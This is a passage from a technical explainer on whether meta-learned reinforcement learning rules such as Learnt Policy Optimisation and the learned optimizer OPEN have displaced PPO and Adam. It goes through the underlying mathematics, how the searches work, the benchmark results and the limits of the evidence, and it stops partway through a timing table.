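# Have machine-discovered reinforcement learning algorithms replaced PPO and Adam in practice?

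## What PPO and Adam do, and what it would take to replace them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the angles of a robot's joints or the screen of a game), picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training changes the agent to increase its return, the total reward it collects. Much of this training uses two hand-designed methods. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017, sets the direction in which the agent's behaviour should change and discourages large changes. Adam, an optimizer from 2014, turns that direction into a change to each parameter of the agent's neural network. Since 2020 several groups have used computer search to look for something better than PPO or Adam.

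### Policies, advantages and ratios

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Improving the policy depends on identifying which actions turned out better than usual. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows that policy. The advantage is the difference, A = Q(s, a) − V(s). An action with A = 1 yields one more unit of return than the agent's average from that state. The exact values are unknown, so PPO trains a network to predict V and estimates A from the rewards the agent received.

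The obvious next step is to make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Taking many such steps on the same batch reduces the need to collect more experience, which is slow, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that it often leads to "destructively large policy updates". The advantages describe the old policy, so they become less reliable as the new one moves away from it.

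PPO measures that movement action by action, with the probability ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}.$$

Every batch starts at r = 1. If r reaches 1.5, the new policy is half as likely again to take that action.

### The clipped objective

For each sampled action PPO computes the following quantity, and it adjusts the policy to make the average over the batch as large as possible:

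$$L = \min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Clipping sets any r above 1 + ε to 1 + ε and any r below 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The usual value of ε is 0.2.

Clipping stops the policy from moving too far toward an apparent gain but still lets it move back. If an action has A = 1 and its ratio has already risen to r = 1.5, the first term is 1.5 and the second is clipped to 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, and it would still be 1.2 at r = 1.6 or r = 3, so the gradient with respect to r is zero and this sample no longer contributes to the policy update. If A = −1 at the same ratio, the two terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is now the unclipped term, −1.5, so the gradient is not zero and pushes r back down.

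Clipping only removes the incentive to raise r above 1.2. All actions share one network, so updates from other samples in the batch can still push r past 1.2, and measurements of PPO in practice have shown that this happens.

Schulman and his co-authors tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without any limit on the update, the average was −0.39, lowered by one task on which training left the agent far worse than random. With ε = 0.2, it was 0.82. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average reward over the whole of training on 30 games, and ACER, a more complicated method, had the best on 18. On performance at the end of training, ACER won 28 games and PPO won 19. PPO was not the strongest on every measure, but it was simple, needed only a few lines of change to existing code,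 and became a standard method. Its clipped objective was still the starting point in 2026 for *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, which proposes an alternative for training language models.

### Clipping as a drift function

A little algebra turns the clip into a penalty, and this is the form that made part of PPO searchable. Start from the plain objective rA and subtract whatever clipping takes away:

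$$L = rA - \text{ReLU}\big([\,r - \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,]\,A\big)$$

ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. With A = 1 and r = 1.5, the penalty is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, and subtracting it from 1.5 gives 1.2 again. This penalty for moving away from the old policy is PPO's drift function.

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, asked which other penalties could stand in its place. For a penalty f(r, A) that depends on the ratio and the advantage, their conditions come down to these:

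- f is never negative;
- f is zero at r = 1, so standing still costs nothing;
- f is flat at r = 1, meaning that its slope with respect to r is zero there.

The penalty |r − 1| shows why the last condition is needed. It meets the first two but has a sharp corner at r = 1. For an action with A = 0.5, raising r from 1 to 1.1 gains 0.05 but adds a penalty of 0.1, so the agent keeps its current policy even though a better one is within reach. If a penalty is flat at r = 1, a small enough step adds almost no penalty, so it cannot block improvement in this way. PPO's drift meets the condition because it is zero for all r from 0.8 to 1.2.

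Kuba and his co-authors proved that, for any drift that meets the conditions, the return never falls from one update to the next and the policy converges to an optimal one. The proof assumes exact advantages and an exact maximisation at every update. Real training uses sampled estimates and a few gradient steps, so the theorem is a good reason to search among valid drifts but only weak evidence that any particular one will work.

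It also does not rank them. A fixed penalty on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is also valid, but it scored between 0.62 and 0.72 in the 2017 robot tests, while clipping scored 0.82. Two rules with the same guarantee can differ a good deal in practice, and a search can exploit that difference.

### Adam's update

PPO produces a gradient, one number per network parameter. An optimizer must then decide how large a step to take on each. Schulman and his co-authors recommended Adam for this, so an ordinary PPO run contains both methods. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave the update as

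$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + 10^{-8}}$$

Here θ is a parameter, α is the step size (0.001 by default), m̂ is a running average of the gradient and v̂ is a running average of its square. At each step, the first average keeps 90% of its old value and adds 10% of the new gradient, while the second keeps 99.9% of its old value. Both averages start at zero, and the hats show that they have been corrected for this. The update has a minus sign because Adam minimises, so PPO code passes it the negative of the PPO objective.

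Suppose the first gradient is 5. After correction, m̂ = 5 and v̂ = 25, so the step is 0.001 × 5/√25 = 0.001. A gradient of 0.05 would have given the same step. The overall scale of the gradients therefore doesn't affect Adam's steps, but their consistency does. When the gradients keep changing sign, m̂ shrinks towards zero while v̂ does not, so the steps get smaller. Each step is limited to roughly α, which Kingma and Ba compare to a trust region around the current parameters. PPO, by contrast, discourages large changes in the probabilities that the agent computes from those parameters.

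Kingma and Ba tested Adam on tasks such as classifying handwritten digits and film reviews, where the data stay the same throughout training. A reinforcement learning agent changes its own data as it learns, because a new policy visits new states. This difference is the main argument for an optimizer built for reinforcement learning, and Adam's formula has no term for it.

### The two loops of meta-training

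Replacing a piece of this machinery by search takes two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training. It takes a candidate rule with settings φ (often the weights of a small neural network), starts a fresh agent, trains it from beginning to end with that rule and records how well the finished agent performs. One pass is an inner run. The outer loop changes φ so that the next agents finish with a higher return. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, write the target as

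$$F(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(\pi_K)\,\big|\,\phi\big],$$

the expected return η of the policy π after the K-th and last update of an inner run.

Researchers have several ways to maximise F. Evolution strategies, which Lu and his co-authors used, add random noise to φ, complete an inner run with each noisy version, and shift φ towards the noise that produced the better agents. Meta-gradient methods differentiate through the agent's own updates. This calculation is very long, so in practice researchers cut it short, which biases the result. A language model can also write candidate rules as code, read their scores and propose the next ones. These searches typically try tens of candidates, while evolving programs by random mutation takes thousands. Meta-training takes so much compute because all of these methods learn only from inner runs.

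The choice of search method is separate from the choice of what to replace. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several search methods on learned algorithms that replace different parts of training:

| Part replaced | Hand-designed version | Learned example | What the learned part takes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift function | PPO's clipping | Learnt Policy Optimisation | The ratio r and the advantage A |
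| Optimizer | Adam | OPEN | Gradients, their running averages, the condition of the network, progress through training |
| Whole update rule | An actor-critic update, in which a learned value function guides the policy | Learned Policy Gradient | Rewards, ends of episodes, action probabilities, the agent's own predictions |

DeepMind's DiscoRL belongs in the bottom row. Further down the table, the search has more freedom and less built-in structure. A learned drift function can keep the guarantee from *Mirror Learning* because its designers can build the network to satisfy the conditions. A whole learned update rule has no such guarantee, and the search must find much of what PPO already contains. Lu and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that attempts to discover algorithms with little built-in structure had so far failed to beat hand-made ones.

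### Where researchers test the rules

A rule that does well in the environments used for meta-training may simply fit them. The evidence that counts comes from held-out environments, and the same few names recur:

- Brax is a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to walk, run or reach. Freeman, Frey and colleagues, in *Brax*, wrote it so that the simulation and the learning run on the same chip, and a complete training can finish within minutes.
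- MinAtar, by Young and Tian (2019), in *MinAtar*, shrinks five Atari games to a 10 × 10 grid, which removes most of the work of interpreting images.
- Atari means the original Atari 2600 games, which *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned into a test bed. The standard budget is 200 million frames per game.
- ProcGen, from *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), has 16 games that generate new levels at random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising them.
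- Craftax is a fast survival and dungeon game by Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*. Its simpler version, Craftax-Classic, copies an earlier game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft.
- NetHack is a turn-based dungeon game of about fifty floors. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) made it a benchmark, and human players usually need years to win it once.

Test environments differ enormously in how much computing they need and how much room they leave for improvement. Five runs on each of fifty-odd Atari games take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor (GPU), according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). The outer loop of meta-training needs very many inner runs, which is why faster environments such as Brax and MinAtar are popular for it. On Craftax-Classic, plain PPO reaches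 about 90% of the maximum return in 51 minutes on a single GPU, so a new rule given that much experience could hardly beat it there except by learning faster. On the full Craftax, Matthews and his co-authors found that PPO and several methods with added exploration made little progress.

Researchers commonly summarize results over many games with the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 12, the mean is 1.95, mostly because of the 12, while the IQM is 0.6. Agarwal and his co-authors recommended the IQM because the median, also a common choice, is unreliable with few runs. On a small Atari benchmark, they estimated that a dependable median needs 50 to 100 runs per game, when researchers usually did 3 to 10. The IQM's drawback for judging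 a possible default is that it ignores the worst quarter of runs, so a rule that fails completely on a fifth of the tasks can score as well as one that does only moderately badly on them.

### Four tests of displacement

"Better than PPO" can mean anything from one good learning curve to a change in what people use. Four tests separate the possibilities.

1. The rule beats an equally tuned PPO or Adam on held-out environments. Equal treatment has to cover scoring as well as tuning. In one Atari comparison, Agarwal and his co-authors took an older method that appeared to trail a newer one, scored it by the newer one's protocol, and got results far above those published for the newer method.

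2. Other groups repeat the result. Meta-training is so costly that researchers usually do it once per algorithm. Goldie and colleagues followed this custom. They trained 16 agents with each finished rule, which shows how much the agents vary, but they ran the search itself from a single random seed. A second search might find a better rule or a worse one, and only a repetition can tell.

3. The gain repays the cost of meta-training. Some searches have used thousands of months of chip time, as Goldie and colleagues note. Suppose a search costs as much as 10,000 ordinary training runs and its rule saves a tenth of each later run. It breaks even after 100,000 runs, which is plausible for a rule that the whole field adopts and hopeless for one that a single laboratory uses.

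4. Practitioners take the rule up as a default, the thing they reach for when they have no special reason to choose otherwise. A high score does not settle this. PPO lost to ACER on final Atari performance in Schulman and colleagues' own comparison and became a standard method anyway, so a successor also has to be easy to implement and hard to break.

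## A learned drift function and the formula drawn from it

Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), which Lu and colleagues published in 2022, changes only PPO's drift function, replacing the clipping penalty with a small neural network. It uses PPO's own code to collect experience, estimate advantages and take gradient steps. An outer search set the network's weights by training thousands of agents on one simulated robot. The researchers then plotted the function that the network had learned and wrote a two-line formula that imitates it, called Discovered Policy Optimisation. The formula matters more than the network for replacing PPO, since anyone with a working PPO program can add it in a few lines.

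### The drift network

For each sampled action, the network receives eight numbers computed from the probability ratio r and the advantage A. Four are 1 − r, log r and their squares, and the other four are these multiplied by A. The network has one hidden layer of 128 units and returns a single number, the penalty. The program first normalises the advantages within each batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so A = 1 means one standard deviation better than the batch average. The squares, products and logarithms make complicated functions easier for a small network to learn. The exact list of inputs seems to matter little, because shorter searches with other versions also produced good rules.

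All eight numbers are zero at r = 1, and the network has no constant terms, so its raw output there is also zero. A last step subtracts 0.000001 and replaces any negative result with zero, which keeps the penalty at exactly zero for ratios very close to 1. Every network built this way meets the drift conditions from *Mirror Learning*, whatever its weights, so every rule the search produces has that guarantee.

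Lu and colleagues considered giving the network more information, such as progress through training or the type of task. They decided against it because such quantities differ in scale across environments, and because a function of many inputs is hard to plot and compare with PPO.

They also built PPO's penalty into the network. If g is the output of the trainable part, the full drift function is

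$$f(r,A) = \text{ReLU}\Big(g(r,A) - 10^{-6} + \text{ReLU}\big([\,r-\text{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,]A\big)\Big)$$

When g is close to zero, as it is at the start of the search, the rule is almost exactly PPO. With ε = 0.2, PPO's penalty at A = 1 and r = 1.5 is 0.3. If the search lowers g to −0.29 at that point, the penalty falls to 0.01 and the clip has almost no effect. The set-up therefore also tests PPO, because the search could gain nothing by moving g away from zero if clipping were the best possible drift.

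### The outer search

The search uses evolution strategies, which estimate how the weights φ should change to raise the final return F(φ):

$$\nabla F \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\phi+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Each εᵢ is a vector of random noise with one entry per weight, and σ sets the size of the noise. Lu and colleagues drew the noise in opposite pairs, so one agent trained with φ + σε and another with φ − σε. If the first agent finishes with a return of 5,200 and the second with 4,800, the weights move in the direction of ε, in proportion to the difference of 400. If the two returns are equal, the pair has no effect.

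Because only the final return counts, a rule whose agents learn slowly at first but finish with a higher return will beat one whose agents improve quickly and then stall. Meta-gradient methods can miss this advantage because they cut the gradient calculation short.

The inner runs all used one Brax environment, Ant, where a four-legged body learns to walk. The search took two days on one machine with four GPUs. Lu and colleagues were surprised that a rule learned in one environment worked in others. They also ran the search in other Brax environments, found that the drift functions generally looked alike, and presented the one from Ant as LPO.

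### Starting from scratch

In a separate search, the researchers left PPO's penalty out of the network. The resulting rule, LPO-Zero, still reproduces part of PPO. For negative advantages, it removes the incentive to lower an action's probability further once the ratio of new to old probability falls below a threshold, much as clipping does. It has no such threshold for positive advantages, and agents trained with it performed much worse than those trained with LPO.

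This suggests that starting near PPO helps, but the two searches differed in other ways. LPO-Zero had a hidden layer twice as wide with a different activation function, and it trained on several Brax environments at once (Lu and colleagues say five in their main text but list four in the appendix). It went through about 400 outer updates, compared with about 700 for LPO. LPO-Zero's search used 350 chips, so a shortage of hardware does not explain the gap. Both rules were still improving when their searches stopped, so LPO-Zero might have narrowed the gap with more time.

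LPO is therefore best understood as a machine-made revision of PPO. The search that did not build on PPO failed to produce a competitive drift function.

### Rollback and cautious optimism

To find out what the network had learned, Lu and colleagues plotted the slope of the objective with respect to r for many combinations of r and A. The next gradient step makes an action more probable if the slope is positive and less probable if it is negative. In PPO, the slope is A until clipping sets in and zero after that. LPO's slope differs from PPO's in two regions.

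The first is where an action has a negative advantage and has already become less probable. PPO stops updating on such an action once r is below 1 − ε. LPO's slope turns positive at roughly the same threshold, so the update pushes the probability back up. This is called rollback, a name taken from a hand-designed variant of PPO published in 2020. The agent keeps trying the action at a moderate rate, which helps if the action only looked bad because of an unlucky sample or a poor advantage estimate.

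The other region contains actions with a positive advantage that have already become more probable. PPO stops reinforcing them once r reaches 1 + ε. LPO continues to reinforce them, but with a slope that shrinks as r grows, and shrinks fastest for the largest advantages. Lu and colleagues call this cautious optimism. They suggest that it helps because extreme advantages may be errors of the network that predicts V.

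Both features affect the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the available actions. In 10 runs on Ant, entropy fell during training under PPO, LPO and the formula, but it stayed significantly higher under LPO and the formula than under PPO. Higher entropy means the agent explores more. LPO produces this effect through its drift function, without the entropy bonus that practitioners often add to the objective for this purpose.

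It is less clear that optimism causes the improvement. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) proposes a hand-designed objective that is more pessimistic than PPO's. On average, it should take smaller steps than PPO towards actions with positive advantages and larger steps away from those with negative ones. In MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, it also kept entropy higher than PPO did and reached higher final rewards. An optimistic rule and a pessimistic one thus have the same reported benefit over PPO. PPO's standard form may explore too little on simulated robots, and several different changes may correct this.

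### The closed form

The formula reproduces both features with a separate line for each sign of the advantage:

$$f(r,A)=\begin{cases}\text{ReLU}\big((r-1)A-2\tanh((r-1)A/2)\big) & A\ge 0\\[4pt] \text{ReLU}\big(A\log r-0.6\tanh(A\log r/0.6)\big) & A<0\end{cases}$$

The agent maximises rA − f, as in PPO. The function tanh(z) is close to z when z is small and levels off at 1 when z is large. Near r = 1, the two terms inside each ReLU therefore nearly cancel, and the penalty is tiny. Further from r = 1, the tanh term levels off and the penalty grows.

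Differentiating rA − f gives the slope of the objective on the side of r = 1 where the penalty is active:

$$\text{slope}=\begin{cases}A\big[1-\tanh^2((r-1)A/2)\big] & A>0,\ r>1\\[4pt] A\big[1-\tanh^2(A\log r/0.6)/r\big] & A<0,\ r<1\end{cases}$$

On the other side the penalty is zero and the slope is simply A, the same as in PPO.

For a good action with A = 1 whose probability has risen by half, r = 1.5 and (r − 1)A/2 = 0.25. Since tanh(0.25) is about 0.245, and its square is about 0.06, the slope is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. The formula therefore still reinforces the action at almost full strength, whereas PPO's slope at this point is 0. The formula's penalty is 0.01, compared with 0.3 for PPO.

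Another example is a bad action whose probability has halved, so that A = −1 and r = 0.5. Then A log r = 0.693, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.155. The tanh of that is 0.819, its square is 0.672, and dividing by r gives 1.34. The slope is −1 × (1 − 1.34) = +0.34, so the next step pushes the action's probability back up. PPO's slope is again 0.

The same calculation at other points shows the shape of the whole rule, with ε = 0.2 for PPO:

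| Advantage A | Ratio r | PPO's slope | The formula's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0 | +8.98 |

At r = 2, an action with A = 3 gets a weaker push than one with A = 1, so the formula limits the effect of extreme advantages. For A = −1, the formula keeps lowering the action's probability well past the point where PPO stops. Below about r = 0.56, it pushes the probability back up, and this push becomes very strong as the ratio approaches zero. For A = −2, the reversal comes earlier, at about r = 0.70.

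The points at which the formula's slope fades or changes sign also depend on the scale of the advantages, because A sits inside the tanh. In PPO, doubling every advantage doubles the slopes but leaves the thresholds at 0.8 and 1.2. The constants 2 and 0.6 suit normalised advantages, so a program that skips the normalisation would in effect run a different rule.

Researchers did the last stage of this discovery by hand, which Goldie and colleagues describe as a manual distillation of LPO. They looked at the plots, decided which features mattered and found a formula that reproduced them. The researchers left out one feature that LPO learned consistently, sharp spikes in the slope around r = 1, because adding it did not improve performance. They suspect the spikes are a by-product of how they built the network.

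### Results on Brax and MinAtar

Lu and colleagues compared PPO, LPO and the formula on eight Brax tasks and four MinAtar games, running each method 10 times on each task. They published the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. In four of the Brax tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Walker2d), a simulated body learns to move forward. In the other four (Fetch, Grasp, Reacher and UR5e), a body or a robot arm has to reach a target or pick something up.

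According to the caption to the Brax curves, both new rules beat PPO "across most environments" and vary less from run to run. Lu and colleagues do not name the exceptions, and elsewhere in the paper they state more broadly that the formula outperforms PPO on the evaluated environments. Their entry for a prize for human-competitive results lists Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah as tasks on which the formula wins. It lists no reaching or grasping tasks, so PPO may have matched or beaten the formula on some of those. The omission is weak evidence, however, because Lu and colleagues chose tasks on which PPO's designers had also reported results. LPO was also learned on Ant, so only three of the four wins are on held-out tasks.

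Lu and colleagues also claim better performance than PPO on four MinAtar games (Asterix, Breakout, Freeway and Space Invaders), again without a figure for each game. An agent in MinAtar picks from a few discrete moves on a small grid, while one in Brax sets continuous forces on its joints. Because the tasks differ so much, a drift function learned on Ant that also works in MinAtar is probably not just exploiting the physics of one body.

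How much the wins mean depends on how well PPO was set up. On Brax, the researchers used the simulator's own PPO program with its default settings for each task, and ran LPO and the formula with the same settings. They added advantage normalisation to all three methods because it improved PPO in most environments. Foerster's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning at the Hyperscale*, label the Brax results for both LPO and the formula as runs with Brax's PPO defaults. On MinAtar, the researchers tuned PPO and then reused its settings for LPO and the formula.

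Reusing PPO's settings puts the new rules at a disadvantage, since nobody looked for settings that suit them. The defaults for training length and the number of passes over each batch also differ between Brax tasks, so LPO had to run with settings that were not used on Ant. But the Brax comparison also favors LPO in one way, because the outer search adapted it to Brax's program over thousands of inner runs while PPO kept its default clipping range. A stricter test would have used part of that effort to tune PPO's own settings, especially ε and an entropy bonus, since higher entropy is one of LPO's main effects. The MinAtar comparison is fairer because PPO was tuned there, but it covers only four small games.

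Lu and colleagues raise a related concern, that the search might have fitted LPO to code-level details of the PPO program around it. Brax's version includes many design choices that favour speed over learning from as little experience as possible. If the search did fit LPO to such details, the formula could lose its advantage in another PPO program, even on the same task. That would be a serious weakness in a default, because people run PPO in many different programs. Still, Lu and colleagues wrote in their prize entry that the formula or later variants "could plausibly become the next widely-used standard".

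### Later reruns

Two years later, *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the search, meta-training LPO on MinAtar's Space Invaders instead of Ant and testing it on both MinAtar and Brax. The paper also trained a time-aware version, whose network receives the original eight inputs and a second copy of them multiplied by n/N, the fraction of training the agent has completed. The extra inputs are also zero at r = 1, so the guarantee still holds.

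The time-aware version significantly outperformed both PPO and ordinary LPO on a wide range of tasks in the two suites. It often overtook PPO only towards the end of training. That fits a search that optimizes only the final return, and Jackson and colleagues take it as a sign that PPO settles on a policy too early. They do not say in their discussion whether ordinary LPO also beat PPO, which would have replicated the 2022 result.

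Their plots show that the best drift changes during training. At the beginning, the time-aware version looks like LPO. It rolls back actions with negative advantages, does not clip those with positive ones and raises entropy. By the end, it rolls back actions with positive advantages, does not clip those with negative ones and lowers entropy, so the policy concentrates on the actions that have worked. If this pattern holds generally, a fixed formula such as Discovered Policy Optimisation must be a compromise that explores too much near the end of a run.

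The evidence from this rerun is weaker than from the original. Jackson and colleagues used three runs per task instead of 10. They took PPO's settings from PureJaxRL, a fast PPO program that Lu wrote, but conditions were not identical because one training setting was 8.0 for LPO and 0.5 for PPO. The two papers also share a joint first author, Lu, and a last author, Foerster. Foerster was also a senior author when Goldie and colleagues retrained LPO in 2025 to compare search methods. These papers show that the group can repeatedly find useful drift functions from different starting environments, but none of them is an independent replication against a tuned PPO.

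*Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) also applies the approach to training language models. It uses evolution strategies with paired noise to learn a mirror map, a function that defines how to measure the distance between two policies. The outer search scores each candidate map by how well a model trained with it solves mathematics problems or writes working code. The paper shares LPO's idea of learning the penalty for policy change, but it learns a new function instead of reusing the 2022 formula.

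## Learned optimizers in place of Adam

Agents trained with Learnt Policy Optimisation still rely on Adam to turn gradients into parameter changes. A learned optimizer replaces Adam with a small neural network that takes each parameter's gradient, along with other information, and returns the change to make. Researchers first built learned optimizers for supervised learning, in which a model trains on a fixed set of examples. The most ambitious of these failed on reinforcement learning. OPEN, which was designed for reinforcement learning, beat a tuned Adam, but only on small tasks.

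### VeLO and Optim4RL

In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues aimed to build one optimizer for all of deep learning, and used 4,000 months of chip time to meta-train it. For each block of weights, a recurrent network generates a second, smaller network, which computes the step for every parameter in the block. The user doesn't choose a learning rate (the step size α in Adam's formula), but must fix the number of training steps in advance. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) lists the claims made for VeLO, including a fourfold speed-up over Adam with a tuned learning rate on half of the designers' test tasks, and a sixteenfold speed-up on 14% of them.

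VeLO's meta-training tasks included image classifiers, autoencoders and Transformers, but no reinforcement learning. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that when Metz and his co-authors tried VeLO on agents, the reward stagnated and learning stopped after a point, and that its own test had the same result.

Lan, Mahmood and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore meta-trained an optimizer, Optim4RL, on reinforcement learning itself. Its structure is close to Adam's, and before meta-training it roughly follows the sign of Adam's step. They trained it on a few toy tasks and reported that it generalised strongly to complex tasks it had not seen. Generalising in this sense means training new agents successfully, which an optimizer can do without being better than Adam. Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization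 Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, found that Optim4RL did not consistently beat hand-designed optimizers, either in Lan and colleagues' tests or in their own. In some environments their search never improved it beyond its starting point. However, they set its learning rate to a tenth of Adam's because tuning it would have taken too much compute.

The usual explanation for these failures is that training a reinforcement learning agent is harder than training on a fixed dataset. The agent's data keep changing, so running averages of past gradients soon go out of date. The gradients are also noisy, biased and correlated with one another. Some neurons stop responding during training, and the network gradually loses its ability to fit new targets (plasticity loss). Following the gradient too closely can also settle the policy on a mediocre strategy before the agent has explored. An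 optimizer meta-trained on supervised tasks has had no chance to learn to handle these problems. Adding reinforcement learning to the training mixture might help, but Goldie and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for an optimizer that lacks the means to target them. VeLO may have a further handicap because it uses the training loss as an input, and PPO's loss does not fall steadily as the agent improves.

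### How OPEN computes a step

OPEN stands for Learned Optimization for Plasticity, Exploration and Non-stationarity, after the three difficulties that guided its design. For every parameter of the agent, the optimizer receives 19 numbers:

| Input | Numbers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, as a sign and a logarithm | 2 | Direction and size of the current signal |
| Six running averages of the gradient, from short to long memory, in the same form | 12 | Momentum over several time spans, where Adam has one |
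| Current value of the parameter | 1 | Lets the step depend on the size of the weight |
| Progress through the whole of training | 1 | Lets behaviour change as the agent learns |
| Progress through the updates on the current batch | 1 | Lets steps change while the data stay the same |
| Dormancy of the neuron that the parameter feeds | 1 | Flags neurons that have stopped responding |
| Position of the layer in the network | 1 | Allows different treatment of early and late layers |

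Dormancy is a neuron's average output, ignoring sign, divided by the average for its layer. A value of zero means the neuron never activates. Like VeLO, OPEN requires the length of training to be set in advance, because one of its inputs is the fraction of training completed.

The 19 numbers enter a recurrent network with eight units, which keeps a separate memory for each parameter. Two layers of 16 units follow, and then three outputs, d, b and c. All parameters share the same network weights. The provisional step is

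$$\hat u = 0.001\,d\,\exp(0.001\,b) + 0.001\,c\,z,$$

where z is fresh random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. OPEN then subtracts the average of û over all parameters, which keeps the weights from growing until the calculation breaks down, and subtracts the result from the parameter. If d = 2, b = 0, c = 0.5 and z = −1, the provisional step is 0.002 − 0.0005 = 0.0015. With an average of 0.0004 over all parameters, this parameter falls by 0.0011.

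The noise term applies only to the network that chooses actions, because the network that predicts values does not need to explore. Adam has no such term. The noise changes the agent's behaviour in ways that following the gradient would not, and it can reactivate a dormant neuron that receives no gradient.

### Meta-training through PPO

Goldie and colleagues used evolution strategies again, and scored each candidate optimizer by the final return of a PPO agent trained with it. They replaced the returns with ranks before updating the optimizer, so that the scale of a game's rewards would not affect the update. For Breakout, they ran about 500 generations of 64 candidates, which required about 32,000 complete PPO runs of 10 million steps each. They kept PPO's own settings fixed, including its clipping range of 0.2.

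The Adam baseline was reasonably strong. For each environment, Goldie and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the decay constants of both running averages, and whether the learning rate shrank to zero during training. They ran each combination four times and kept the one with the highest final return.

In the first tests, a separate OPEN optimizer was meta-trained for each of five environments and evaluated in that same environment, with 16 runs each. OPEN significantly outperformed every baseline on three MinAtar games, Asterix, Breakout and Freeway. It performed about as well as Lion, another machine-discovered optimizer, on Space Invaders, and about as well as the hand-designed optimizers on the Brax robot Ant. Its agents often started more slowly than Adam's and overtook them later, as happened with the time-aware version of LPO. These results show only that OPEN can learn a better rule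 than Adam for environments it was trained on.

Some of the gap may also come from the learning rates tried for Adam, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.01. Adam's best rate was 0.01 on Breakout and 0.001 on Freeway, the two ends of that range, so a better rate for either game may lie outside it. The win on Asterix is the most convincing because Adam's best rate there, 0.003, was well inside the range.

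A second test used a single optimizer for all four MinAtar games, while Adam had separate settings for each. OPEN was the only optimizer with a higher combined score than Adam. Most of its advantage came from Asterix, where it scored about twice as much as Adam. It also scored clearly higher on Breakout, but slightly lower on Freeway and Space Invaders. The search encouraged this imbalance because it divided the return on each game by Adam's and averaged the ratios. A candidate that doubles Adam's score on one game and scores 5% lower on the other three averages 1.21, which counts as a large improvement.

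Goldie and colleagues tested which parts of OPEN matter by removing them one at a time on a shortened Breakout, repeating the search 17 times for each version. Every removal lowered the return, and removing dormancy lowered it drastically. The repeats are useful because the main results each come from a single search. In Deep Sea, an environment that rewards only persistent exploration, OPEN's noise helped considerably on large versions of the task and hurt slightly on small ones. However, the standard design struggled there, and OPEN needed separate optimizers for the policy and value networks.

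### Held-out environments

To test generalisation, Goldie and colleagues meta-trained OPEN on randomly generated gridworlds, in which an agent moves around a small board collecting objects. They tuned Adam on the same gridworlds, then compared the two on six kinds of gridworld and maze outside the range used for meta-training, with 64 runs on each. OPEN beat Adam on all six, and did so with agent networks from half to eight times the width used in meta-training. It also beat Adam at every training length they tried, except for the shortest runs in a couple of environments.

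These tests used Adam's gridworld settings without retuning them, so they compare how well OPEN transfers with how well those settings transfer. A practitioner with a new task, however, would normally retune Adam.

Craftax-Classic provides that comparison. Without further meta-training, OPEN did much better there than Adam with its gridworld settings, but slightly worse than Adam tuned on Craftax-Classic. The tuned Adam runs also used PPO settings chosen for the game, while OPEN used those from the gridworlds, so the PPO settings may explain some or all of tuned Adam's lead. However, Adam's best learning rate was again the highest one tried, so a wider search might have increased that lead. OPEN's practical benefit here is that it saves tuning, since it came close to tuned Adam on an unfamiliar game without being tuned for it.

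The group retrained OPEN in its 2025 comparison of search methods, but that is not an outside replication.

### Time and memory per step

A learned optimizer runs a neural network for every parameter at every update, which takes longer than Adam's few arithmetic operations. Goldie and colleagues timed 16 PPO runs per environment on four GPUs. The table gives the results in seconds, using the versions of OPEN and Optim4RL trained for a single task:

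| Optimizer | Freeway | Breakout | Space Invaders | Asterix | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 83 | 44 | 50 | 96 | 303 |
| Adam | 91 | 53 | 58 | 105 | 333 |
| Optim4RL | 127 | 85 | 90 | 131 | 404 |
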